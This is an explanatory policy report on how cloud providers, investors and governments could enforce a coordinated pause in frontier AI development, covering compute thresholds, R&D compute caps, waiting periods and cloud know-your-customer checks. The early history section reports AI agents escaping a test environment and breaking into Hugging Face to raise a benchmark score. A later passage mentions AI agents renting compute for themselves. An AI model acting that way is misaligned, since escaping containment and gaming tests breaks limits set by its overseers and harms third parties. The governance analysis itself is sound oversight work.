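# How compute providers, investors and states could enforce a coordinated pause in AI development

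## What a coordinated pause is and why it needs outside enforcers

In a coordinated pause, several AI developers stop defined kinds of work at the same time, under shared conditions for starting and ending the pause. No such pause has taken place yet. It would mainly bind frontier developers, the few companies that train models at or near the highest current level of capability, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. People who want a pause, or at least the means to call one, fear that AI systems will soon improve faster than anyone can test or control them.

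Pacing is milder than a pause because it slows the rate at which capabilities improve while development continues. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote that pacing means taking enough time to make models safe and letting outside evaluators confirm the result, rather than halting training. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

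A company can also slow down alone. OpenAI stopped parts of its frontier work in the summer of 2026 after a security incident, according to *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Axios, 2026). In November, Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, according to *AI* (Parekh, 2026). But a company can end such a pause whenever it likes, and its rivals keep working in the meantime. Anthropic has argued that a lone pause would only change who leads, and *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) gives this as the reason a pause has to be collective.

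### From the 2023 open letter to September 2026

The idea of a coordinated pause became widely known in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter that gathered more than 31,000 signatures. It called on all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. It asked that the pause be public and verifiable, and that governments impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. No laboratory paused. Felstead argues that this was because none could be confident the others would follow.

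*Coordinated Pausing*, by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, proposes a mechanism for a coordinated pause in which developers test frontier models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer stops work on it and notifies the others, who stop work on similar models. Work resumes once the developers have dealt with the danger and met defined safety thresholds. The start and end of a pause therefore depend on test results, whereas the 2023 letter specified a period of months.

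In 2026 the proposal was revived within the AI industry. On June 4 Anthropic published an essay on recursive self-improvement, the point at which AI systems design and build their own successors without people driving each step. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that Anthropic's models were by then writing more than 80% of the company's code. Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. Meeting this demanding condition would require several well-resourced laboratories in several countries to stop on the same terms, as Fortune (2026) reported.

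On July 21 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a closed test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to score higher on a cybersecurity test. A week later, employees of the leading developers published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that soon had more than 1,200 signatures. The signers ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development, but they do not ask anyone to slow down now. In *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026), Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of the signers, said they wanted the option of a pause rather than a pause itself.

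The signers also disagreed with one another. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked response to a crisis. Many of the signers were senior, but they made up a small share of the workforce. A rough count that the blogger thezvi quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* puts that share at about 10% of staff at Anthropic, 3% at OpenAI and 2% at Google and its DeepMind laboratory.

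Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that on September 12, Elon Musk of SpaceX (which now owns the AI developer xAI), Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all endorsed Amodei's first essay within nine hours of its publication. Berkowitz adds that it remained to be seen whether the four agreed on what "slow" meant. Global markets dipped the next Monday. Amodei's November essay went further by outlining legislation, which was received coldly outside Anthropic, according to Terry (2026) in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*.

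### The case for and against pausing

Supporters of a pause point out that AI capabilities are advancing faster than government rules and research on alignment (making AI systems do what their developers intend). Felstead cites a finding by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that the length of software tasks AI can complete on its own doubles roughly every four months. Amodei thinks even an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, because researchers can now learn a great deal from current models. In 2023, Amodei saw little use for extra time because the models were too weak to show the failures that matter.

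The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) disputes the premise that self-improving software would lead to an autonomous, all-powerful system. If that is right, a pause would sacrifice a lot for little benefit. The staff statement partly avoids this objection, because preparing the means to slow down requires much less sacrifice than slowing down.

Even if the supporters' premise is right, a pause has drawbacks. Amodei expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and mentions a father who died of an illness that became curable a few years later. The Future of Life Institute answered that society could spend the pause enjoying the systems it already has. That seems only a partial answer, because some of the cures may depend on models that nobody has trained yet. Money is also at stake. Axios estimated in July that roughly 40% of the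 US stock market was tied to AI.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, argues that a slowdown lets adversaries catch up, and Amodei concedes much of this. Amodei wrote that Chinese projects will pull ahead if democracies slow down by more than their lead over China. This objection limits how long a pause among US companies could safely last. It is much weaker against a pause that includes China, but Berkowitz saw no sign in September that anyone there was having similar second thoughts.

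Many critics distrust the companies. Olson (2026), in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely*, explains that Anthropic was about to seek a stock market valuation of some $2 trillion when Amodei called for a slowdown, and that a slowdown brokered by the leading laboratories could preserve their lead. Sacks dared the companies to go first without waiting for government. Anthropic has since done so in a small way by delaying its next model and by waiting 14 days before using a new model to help improve the next, though Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. This distrust is a stronger objection to a pause that the companies police themselves than to a rule written and enforced by outsiders who are independent of them. Critics already doubt that METR is independent enough.

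### Why developers who want a pause may still break it

Suppose two companies, A and B, are at the frontier of AI development and have agreed to pause. The table shows how much each outcome is worth to each company, in billions of dollars. The numbers are invented.

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | A 100, B 100 | A 60, B 110 |
| A races | A 110, B 60 | A 70, B 70 |

If B pauses, A earns $110 billion by racing and $100 billion by pausing. If B races, A earns $70 billion by racing and $60 billion by pausing. A therefore earns $10 billion more by racing whatever B does, and B faces the same choice. So both race and earn $70 billion each, though each would have earned $100 billion if both had paused. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and a promise to pause does not change the payoffs.

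The risk of catastrophe makes racing less attractive, but may not be enough to deter it. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models two countries that can race or hold back. In its illustrative example, the chance of catastrophe is 10% if neither races, 20% if one does and 40% if both do. Each country's payoff is the chance of avoiding catastrophe, multiplied by the value it would then enjoy, minus development costs. Mutual restraint is worth 2.5 to each country and a mutual race only 1.0, but racing alone is worth 3.2. Each country therefore still gains by racing alone if the other holds back, even though this doubles the risk. By the same formula, racing alone would be worth less than mutual restraint if it carried a risk above 34%. Two developers who both believed the risk was that high would each prefer to pause as long as the other did, and would mainly need proof that the other had stopped.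 Anthropic's June statement describes a preference of this kind, but a company might not act on it if a large lead were within reach.

Repeated dealings do not necessarily solve the problem. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms continually choose how fast to develop AI, from a full pause to maximum speed, and can respond to each other's choices. Under certain conditions on risk and how heavily the firms discount the future, the only equilibrium is still for both to race permanently, meaning that no other outcome is one from which neither gains by changing course. Restraint may hold without outside help under other assumptions, but the models show that shared fear of the outcome is not enough to guarantee it.

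### How large a penalty has to be

An outside enforcer can change the numbers in the table. As a simple test, a developer complies when

*p* × *L* > *G*

where *G* is the gain from defecting, *p* is the chance that someone catches the developer in time and acts on it, and *L* is the total loss that follows: the fine plus the value of the lost compute (computing power used for AI) and funding.

If a developer would gain $10 billion by breaking the pause and has a 50% chance of being caught, the loss it faces if caught must exceed $20 billion to deter it. If the fine is $2 billion, lost compute and funding must make up the other $18 billion. Forfeiting the gain counts toward the total. An enforcer that could make the developer delete the forbidden model, and so lose the $10 billion, would need to impose only $10 billion more. The required loss falls as detection improves. It is a little over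 $11 billion at a 90% chance of being caught, and more than $100 billion at 10%.

The penalty has to come in time, because a developer that has already finished its model and built a lead may be able to absorb it. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that in agreements between states, fast verification makes defection less attractive because the defector has little time to build a large lead.

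By the same test, penalties stop working when the expected gain is too large. If a developer expects a $1 trillion prize and has a 50% chance of being caught, only a loss above $2 trillion would deter it. That is about the valuation Anthropic was reported to be seeking, and no fine or funding cut can take more than the company has. Against a gain that large, enforcers have to prevent the training run (the continuous use of many chips to produce or improve one model) rather than threaten to punish it afterwards.

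### Who can impose the loss

The developer of a frontier model depends on chip companies, cloud companies and investors. Chip companies, above all Nvidia, design the processors, and a few factories make them, most importantly those of the Taiwanese company TSMC. Cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google install thousands of these chips in data centres and rent them out. The developer uses them for weeks or months to train a model, then needs more to serve it to customers. Investors buy shares in the developer, which spends much of the proceeds on compute, and they also finance the data centres.

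Compute providers, the companies that rent out or operate these data centres, can act fastest. Once a provider knows that a customer is breaking the pause, it can cut off access within hours, though finding out and making sure the contract allows the cut-off will usually take longer. Chip makers can refuse new deliveries, but this works more slowly because chips already installed keep running, and the shortage may take months to have an effect. Some firms also have several of these roles. Google designs chips, runs a cloud business, trains frontier models and owns a stake in Anthropic. No outside cloud company can switch off Google's own training, and Google would lose money by refusing service to Anthropic.

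Investors and lenders can decline the next funding round, hold back an instalment or demand early repayment if the contract gives them that right. These steps tend to take weeks or months, and a developer with cash in the bank can finish a training run in the meantime. Shareholders in a listed company, as Anthropic now is, can do little at short notice except sell their shares.

Of the three, only governments can compel companies to comply. They can forbid a training run, fine the developer and order cloud companies to refuse service. Such an order also matters because competing companies that agree among themselves to refuse service may break competition law. Governments can act faster when they already have the legal power. A new statute can take years, but in 2026 the US government acted quickly with the powers it had. Anthropic suspended two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks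 to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6, as Nolan reported. Both measures restricted access to finished models. Stopping a training run inside a company is harder, because outsiders may not know it has begun.

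## Writing a pause rule that outsiders can apply

Before a cloud company refuses service, it has to know that its customer has broken the pause. A lender that demands early repayment may have to prove the breach in court. Neither usually employs people who can judge whether an AI model is dangerous, so both would have to guess whether a customer or borrower had broken a rule against "unsafe frontier development". Even though the underlying concern is AI capabilities, the drafter has to define a breach by facts that a non-specialist can check, such as a date, a name on a list or a number in an audited report.

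### What the drafter has to settle

A pause can start on a fixed date or when some condition is met. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, calls a limit unconditional if it applies consistently, and conditional if it depends on something like a risk assessment. A conditional limit may apply to one company but not its rival, or to the same company one week but not the next. Cloud companies and lenders can check a date themselves, but they need somebody else's finding to know whether a condition has been met, so the rule should name who issues that finding and where it is published.

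The rule also has to define what work it prohibits. It could cover only large training runs, or also the experiments that precede them and the use of finished models as research assistants. A cloud company knows how many chips a customer rents and for how long, but often doesn't know what the customer uses them for. A lender sees how much the developer spends on computing. Officials can see whatever the law requires the developer to report.

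The easiest way to define which companies must pause is to list them by name, provided the list also covers subsidiaries and anyone renting chips on a listed company's behalf. Cloud companies and lenders can check their customers against it. Officials still need a criterion for deciding which companies to list. Parekh reports that Amodei's proposed law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so officials would have to define "near".

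Amodei wants government to have the power to block training and releases, through a defined administrative process that prevents arbitrary decisions. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, supports this power but thinks disputed judgement calls are unavoidable because the science of risk assessment is too immature. Cloud companies and lenders can stay out of those disputes if an agency makes the judgement once and publishes a dated notice naming the company and the prohibited work. The pause can end on a date set in that notice or through a second notice, whatever safety conditions the pause is based on.

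The table gives an example of each of five kinds of rule, with the fact that an outsider would check.

| Rule | Example | What an outsider checks |
|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | No training run above 10^25 operations | Chip-hours supplied, or the developer's declared total |
| Capability test | No further training once a model reaches a set score | A tester's certificate |
| Spending threshold | Limits on any company that spends over $1 billion a year on frontier research | Audited accounts |
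| R&D compute cap | At most 15% of a company's compute for making models more capable | An audited breakdown of compute use |
| Waiting period | No use of a new model in AI research for 60 days | The date on which the developer registered the model |

### Compute thresholds

A compute threshold applies a rule to any model trained with more than a set number of arithmetic operations (FLOP). The EU, for example, presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, as *Beyond Training* (2026) explains.

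*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) gives three reasons why training-compute thresholds are popular. There are fairly authoritative methods for measuring compute, developers can estimate the total before a model exists, and the companies that run data centres may be able to verify it. The second reason matters most for a pause, because an enforcer who wants to prevent a training run has to know its size in advance. The report still recommends compute only as an easy first filter, since the amount used in training is a poor guide to risk. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) goes further by proposing that the threshold itself trigger a pause.

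A common estimate of the compute used in training is

training FLOP ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

where *N* is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and *D* is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. Each token costs about two operations per parameter on its way through the model, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters costs about four more. Many models use only some of their parameters for each token, and then *N* counts only the active ones.

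Anthropic does not publish these numbers for its models, but outsiders guess at them. In a comment on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, Vladimir_Nesov suggests that Anthropic's Opus 4 models might have about 450 billion active parameters and 60 training tokens for each. That makes 27 trillion tokens, and

6 × (4.5 × 10^11) × (2.7 × 10^13) ≈ 7.3 × 10^25 FLOP

This estimate is below a threshold of 10^26 but about seven times a threshold of 10^25. Nesov had earlier assumed 650 billion parameters and 120 tokens per parameter, which gives about 3 × 10^26. An informed outsider thus placed the same models first above 10^26 and then below it. A rule cannot rely on such guesses, so it has to require the developer to declare *N* and *D*. A cloud company can then compare the compute they imply with the chip-hours it supplied.

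The formula also covers only pretraining, in which a model learns from a large body of text. Developers then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earned high scores. The rule has to explicitly include the compute used for reinforcement learning.

### How thresholds age

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates the gain at about sixfold a year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today will take 10^25 in about 15 months (6^*t* = 10 gives *t* ≈ 1.29 years). A model as capable as the one in the example above would take less than 10^25 FLOP to train after 13 months.

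The true rate is uncertain, and *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates from threefold to sixtyfold a year. The tenfold drop would take about 25 months at the lowest estimate and 7 months at the highest, so a drafter cannot know how long a fixed number will last.

The 10^26 FLOP threshold already misses some frontier models. On December 4, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10^26 FLOP. The disclosure accompanied *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, an essay by Anthropic's chief science officer (Kaplan, 2026). According to backslashN, the FLOP count includes reinforcement learning.

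Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that relying on a threshold of 10^26 FLOPs alone had left the Hugging Face incident outside the rules, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) from the Chinese news site Phoenix. He said Anthropic has recommended 10^25 since June. The company believes it trains more efficiently than its rivals, so the lower threshold would probably extend the rules to more of its own models than of theirs, which makes the advice more credible. But if training efficiency improves sixfold a year, those gains would offset the tenfold reduction in only about 15 months.

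Anthropic's statement covers most but not all of its models. Nesov thinks the largest, such as Fable, may have used more than 10^26 FLOP. If Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 and newer methods need only a third as much compute, matching it would still take about 10^26. A high threshold may therefore still catch attempts to build the best models, though probably not for long.

*Toward a Global Regime* recommends giving regulators the power to revise thresholds quickly. A drafter could also write scheduled reductions into the rule. To keep up with a sixfold annual gain, the threshold would have to halve roughly every five months. As it fell, more and more companies and universities could afford a run above it, and the enforcers would have to watch all of them. *The Closing Window* adds that dangerous training would eventually fit on small clusters of chips that nobody monitors.

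### What a limit on single training runs leaves out

A developer that gives up its next large training run can carry on with most of its research, including small experiments that test new methods. A thousand experiments of 10^23 FLOP each use 10^26 FLOP in total, but each one uses only a hundredth of the compute needed to reach a threshold of 10^25 FLOP. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) points out that researchers need compute to develop and validate better algorithms, so restricting it may slow their progress. A rule that applies to each run separately loses most of this effect.

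If a pause delays only training runs, better methods pile up unused, which Lifland calls a "software overhang". Capabilities may then jump when the pause ends. Someone could also steal the methods during the pause and use them first.

Developers can also improve a model after pretraining, its main training run, or copy its abilities into another model. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that fine-tuning, which is further training for particular tasks, typically takes less than 1% of the compute of pretraining. In distillation, a developer trains a new model on the output of a stronger one and gets similar abilities for much less compute. A drafter can make the rule cover some of this work by counting all the compute behind a model, including its reinforcement learning and the training of any model it was distilled from.

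Inference, the running of a finished model, is harder to cover with a pause rule. Models that reason at length before answering can do more with no extra training. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned early that laws built around pretraining would miss this shift toward inference. *Beyond Training* compared existing threshold regimes and found that none places any obligation on inference.

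Inference matters especially because AI agents now do AI research. An agent that designs and runs experiments may use a lot of compute without any large training run. METR estimated that AI itself accounts for 80% of the past year's acceleration in Anthropic's research. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) puts the share below 50%. It attributes much of the acceleration to added compute, which Anthropic had good reason to give its researchers as AI made them faster. On either estimate, a rule that ignores agents leaves out a large part of what is speeding up AI development.

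### Capability tests

A test of what a model can do measures danger more directly than a compute threshold does, and it does not become outdated as training becomes more efficient. *Coordinated Pausing* proposes a mechanism in which a failed test stops work at several companies. A cloud company cannot run such tests, but it can read a certificate stating that a named model failed. Choosing what to measure is difficult. *Toward a Global Regime* rejects tests as the main trigger because they may overlook dangers that nobody has thought of, and would use them only to set the compute threshold.

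In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text. Developers would commit not to cross each limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Kaplan welcomed the proposal but objected that loss does not measure what a model gains from reinforcement learning.

*Anthropic の研究* (2026), from the Japanese news site oaoage, reproduces figures that support this objection. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on an index of overall capability. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 but scored 137, while o3 scored 149. A limit on loss could therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. Each company also measures loss with its own code, so officials could not apply one limit to all of them. Anthropic also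 fears that a limit on loss would push developers towards reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous.

Other proposals make the test depend on safety as well. Amodei would block the training or deployment of models that cross a capability threshold without matching gains in safety and security. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI have proposed evolving limits on how intelligent AI systems may become, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, describe a ceiling on risk itself, such as a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month, as estimated by independent assessors. They consider this the ideal because it rewards developers for choosing safer methods, but admit that such estimates are subjective and open to abuse. A lender that cancelled a loan would struggle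 to defend the decision in court if one assessor put the risk at 1.1% and another at 0.9%.

### Spending thresholds

Lenders and tax officials are used to checking what a company spends, so they could apply a spending threshold. Such a threshold also goes out of date more slowly than a compute threshold, because a company that learns to train more cheaply will often spend the savings on more research. One design covers any developer that has spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research in the past 12 months, including compute and staff pay, and has trained at least one model above 10^25 FLOP. California's SB 27, a bill introduced in December 2026, takes this form.

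Spending shows which companies are large enough to matter, but not what they are doing. A company could spend $2 billion on safety research or on a dangerous training run. The threshold therefore works better for listing companies than for triggering the pause. The list might still miss a newcomer with better methods that reaches the frontier for less than $1 billion.

The way a rule counts spending can leave another gap. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing SB 27*, worry about a definition that counts only research on models above 10^25 FLOP. A company that spent $900 million on large models and $600 million on research with smaller ones would then escape the rule, despite spending $1.5 billion in total. A company that makes its own chips could also charge its AI laboratory an artificially low price for them. Counting all AI research spending at market prices would deal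 with both problems.

### R&D compute caps

An R&D compute cap limits the share of a developer's compute that may go into making AI more capable. It covers training runs, experiments and research agents together, which is its main advantage over a compute threshold.

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, explain how a company would show that it complies. The company logs every job on its chips, recording the chip-hours used, the user and the type of work. It converts the hours on different chips into a common unit and sorts the jobs into categories such as capabilities research, safety research and serving customers. About every two weeks, it publishes the totals, and an outside auditor checks them. In their example, a cap reduces the share of compute used for capabilities research from 66% to 20% and raises the share used for serving customers from 19% to 51%.

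Only the auditor has to judge which jobs advance capabilities. A lender just has to compare the published percentage with the cap. Dean and Larsen want companies eventually to report the figures in financial disclosures or under a legal duty, so that they are liable for false ones. Companies may accept some of this, since Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* already proposes publishing how developers allocate their compute.

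How much a cap would slow research depends on how well researchers can work with less compute. Tadepalli uses a formula in which progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If a company cut its research compute from 66% of the total to 15% and kept its labour the same, progress would be about half as fast. In practice it would be slower still, because research agents also run on the capped compute. Larsen and Dean (2026), in a post accompanying the proposal, roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", a period of very rapid AI-driven progress, by a year. They think a year is probably not enough to prevent disaster and would use it to introduce stronger measures.

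Because the cap is a percentage, research can still grow. If a company under a 15% cap doubles its chips, its research limit rises to the equivalent of 30% of its old stock. A strict pause would need either a fixed limit on research compute in addition to the percentage, or a cap of zero. *How to pace the US frontier* describes a cap of zero, with companies temporarily using all their compute to serve customers. For a longer period, it suggests that at least 70% go to customers and 25% to safety research.

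Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, questions whether the extra compute for safety has to come from capability research, and uses an economic model to compare this with taking it from customers. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75%, moving compute from customers to safety research early on lowers it to 51%. If the chance is 25%, it falls to 14%. The best rule Gan tested that also cuts capability research lowers the risk by at most one more percentage point. The result depends on how much service customers can be asked to give up and on how well safety research works, which nobody knows. But it suggests that a minimum share for safety deserves as much attention as the cap.

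### Waiting periods

A waiting period slows the loop in which each model helps build the next. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, only for significantly more capable frontier models, which an agency could extend substantially. Anthropic's own 14-day wait exempts safety and security work, and Amodei said the wait could get longer over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026).

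A workable rule has to specify when the waiting period starts. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) offers one detailed draft, in which the developer sends an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the exact contents of the model. For a set number of days after that filing, the developer may use that version only for safety testing. The wait would initially be 10 days and might rise to 90. Training can continue during the wait, because blocking it would give developers a reason to submit fewer versions for testing.

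An official can easily check the filing date, but testers have to judge whether a model is "significantly" more capable, and the developer benefits from saying it is not. *How to pace the US frontier* avoids this question with a rule based only on age, under which companies could do AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier. Lifland adds that any such rule needs a full account of the company's compute, because staff could otherwise run the new model on chips the auditor doesn't know about.

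Two analyses estimate how much delay a waiting period would cause. The first two columns of results come from Lifland's *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, and the last comes from Gould and Bostock's *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (2026).

| Length of wait | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
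|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days (Lifland: 60 to 90) | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days |

The delays are short because research continues with the previous model, which is only slightly weaker. Both analyses use models from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that favours a slowdown, so their agreement is weak confirmation. Lifland also stresses that the uncertainty is wide. Still, both estimate delays far shorter than the extra year or two that Amodei hopes pacing will provide. Häggström (2026) is harsher in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calling the 14-day offer wholly inadequate. Lifland estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay in pretraining its next model postpones dangerous capabilities even less, by only two or three days, because the rest of its research continues.

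A cap on AI R&D compute takes effect at once, while a waiting period before deployment matters more once AI does most of the research. elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, slightly prefer the cap and would ideally have both. Either rule can fail if it covers only models above a fixed compute threshold. *Analyzing SB 27* warns that a new model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP may already outperform the older, larger models that have completed a wait of several months.

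### Exemptions that are hard to police

Almost every proposal lets safety research continue, but much of that research also makes models more useful. A method that gets a model to follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and a better research assistant. Dean and Larsen would count any job that advances capabilities against the cap, even if it also improves safety. This strict rule may discourage some valuable safety work. *How to pace the US frontier* instead has auditors check whether the company has published its code and results, and with limited exceptions, only published work counts towards the safety minimum. A company has little reason to pass off capability research as safety work if its rivals can read it, and an auditor can confirm that work was published more easily than judge its purpose.

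Serving customers is harder to define than it looks, even though a customer has an account and pays a bill. Developers can train new models on what their systems produce for customers, so Dean and Larsen count the part used for training as capability work. A customer might also be a start-up that uses the developer's newest model for AI research and sells the results back. The developer would then have moved its research outside the cap and the waiting period, and a cloud company would see only ordinary customer traffic. The rule could prohibit developers from buying such research, and auditors could look for payments to the firms that do it.

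An exemption for medicine has strong moral appeal, given the cures that Amodei expects from AI. It is easy to grant for finished models, which hospitals and drug companies can keep using during a pause. Training a new narrow system, such as one that predicts the shapes of proteins, also poses little difficulty. Officials could give such systems a separate threshold, since different kinds of model need very different amounts of compute. But a general model trained for medicine could also write software and do AI research. Its training would look the same to a cloud company as any other frontier run, so an exemption based on the developer's stated purpose would let almost any run through.

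Emergencies may justify a narrower exception. Under annawang's draft, an auditor could release one named version of a model early for a specific incident, such as when a harmful model is already causing damage and a patched one could counter it. The body that sets the rules would then have to confirm or revoke the decision within a fixed number of days. Cloud companies could apply this exception without judging the emergency themselves, because the auditor would specify the exact model and its permitted use.

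## Finding and refusing prohibited training runs in the cloud

If an agency publishes a notice that lists the companies under a pause and forbids training runs above 10^25 FLOP, compute providers have to find such runs among their customers' ordinary work and stop them, usually without seeing anyone's code or data. Banks do something similar when they check who their clients are, watch for suspicious payments and report them to the government. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed extending these know-your-customer checks to anyone who rents a large amount of compute. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) described a broader role in which providers would also secure their data centres, verify what customers do and sometimes restrict their access. It compares this role to the duties of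 airlines, which have to check passengers' identities and refuse boarding in defined cases.

### From the order to the cut-off

Under Egan and Heim's scheme, the provider would first find out who the customer is. It would collect the company's registration papers and the names of its directors, identify every beneficial owner, and check these details against government registries. A beneficial owner is anyone who exercises substantial control over the company or holds at least 25% of it. The customer would also have to say what the compute is for and whether it plans to sublet any of it.

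A company's address reveals little about who owns it. Haslam (2026), in *Two Californian Nvidia AI chip customers are really Chinese-owned*, reports that Nvidia sold advanced chips to two Californian companies with links to Chinese parents. One of the two companies changed its name after the US blacklisted its parent. During a pause, checking who owns a cloud customer could expose a new company that a listed developer controls. It would also make it harder for an AI agent to rent compute for itself, a possibility that Egan and Heim raised in 2023.

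Next, the provider checks the size of the order. Large contracts often state how much compute the customer is buying, but customers can add more later, so the provider has to keep a running total. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes warnings that go off at set fractions of the legal threshold, giving the provider time to investigate before the customer reaches it.

After a warning, the provider works out whether the chips are training a model, running one or doing something unrelated to AI. If they seem to be training one, the provider asks the customer to explain. The best explanation is one the provider can check, such as an auditor's certificate that the run is exempt. If the customer has no good explanation, the provider reports the case to the agency and restricts the service.

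The provider can refuse new orders, slow the run by withdrawing some of the chips, or suspend the work until the agency decides, all without ending the contract. Cutting a run from 100,000 chips to 10,000 would stretch a month of training to about ten months. Egan and Heim see this flexibility as an advantage over controls on chip sales, since a seller cannot take back a chip it has already exported.

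### How many chip-hours a prohibited run takes

Providers bill by the chip-hour, the use of one chip for one hour, so they can estimate training compute from their own invoices. The number of chip-hours in a run is

chip-hours = *C* / (*s* × *u* × 3,600)

where *C* is the training compute in FLOP, *s* is the chip's peak speed in FLOP per second and *u* is utilisation, the share of that speed the run achieves. With a chip that does 10^15 FLOP per second at 40% utilisation, a run of 10^26 FLOP takes

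10^26 / (10^15 × 0.4 × 3,600) ≈ 69 million chip-hours

which is 100,000 chips for 29 days. A run of 10^25 FLOP takes a tenth as much, or 6.9 million chip-hours. On 10,000 chips it would last 29 days, and on 100,000 chips just under three.

The table shows five orders and two possible alarms. One alarm goes off when a customer uses more than 50,000 chips at once, and the other when a customer's total reaches 3.5 million chip-hours, about half of what a 10^25 FLOP training run needs.

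| Order | Chip-hours | Training compute | Alarm at 50,000 chips | Alarm at 3.5 million chip-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 chips for 29 days | 70 million | 10^26 FLOP | Yes | Yes, on day 2 |
| 100,000 chips for 3 days | 7 million | 10^25 FLOP | Yes | Yes, on day 2 |
| 10,000 chips for 29 days | 7 million | 10^25 FLOP | No | Yes, on day 15 |
| 2,000 chips for 145 days | 7 million | 10^25 FLOP | No | Yes, on day 73 |
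| Four customers with 2,500 chips each for 29 days | 1.7 million each | 10^25 FLOP in total | No | Only if the provider knows they belong together |

The alarm on the number of chips misses the slower runs, so a provider should count chip-hours. An alarm designed for a threshold of 10^26 FLOP would go off at 35 million chip-hours and catch only the first order. A customer with 100,000 chips could finish a run of 10^25 FLOP about a day and a half after the alarm, so the provider would have to demand an explanation within hours and be able to suspend the run while it waited for an answer.

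The calculation also depends on how the customer uses the chips. Chips work faster on numbers with fewer bits, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that developers have trained large models in an 8-bit format. If this doubled the chips' speed, the customer would reach 10^25 FLOP just as the alarm went off. A cautious provider would assume double speed and full utilisation. A run of 10^25 FLOP would then take 1.4 million chip-hours, so an alarm set below that level would go off before the run finished.

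These alarms are of little use against the best-known developers. A company that rents 500,000 chips to serve its customers uses 12 million chip-hours a day and would set off the alarm within seven hours without training anything. Counting chip-hours helps find newcomers and hidden affiliates. But a provider can catch a listed developer that trains a model on chips it rented for serving customers only if the provider knows what the developer is running on them.

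### Telling training from other work

Heim and colleagues argue that providers can estimate a workload's type and how much compute it uses, mostly from data they already have. A provider has billing records and can also measure the power the chips draw and the traffic between them. Egan and Heim suggest starting with the network, because customers usually specify how they want the chips connected when they place an order. In a large training run, thousands of chips exchange results constantly for weeks, whereas chips that serve users can mostly work in smaller groups.

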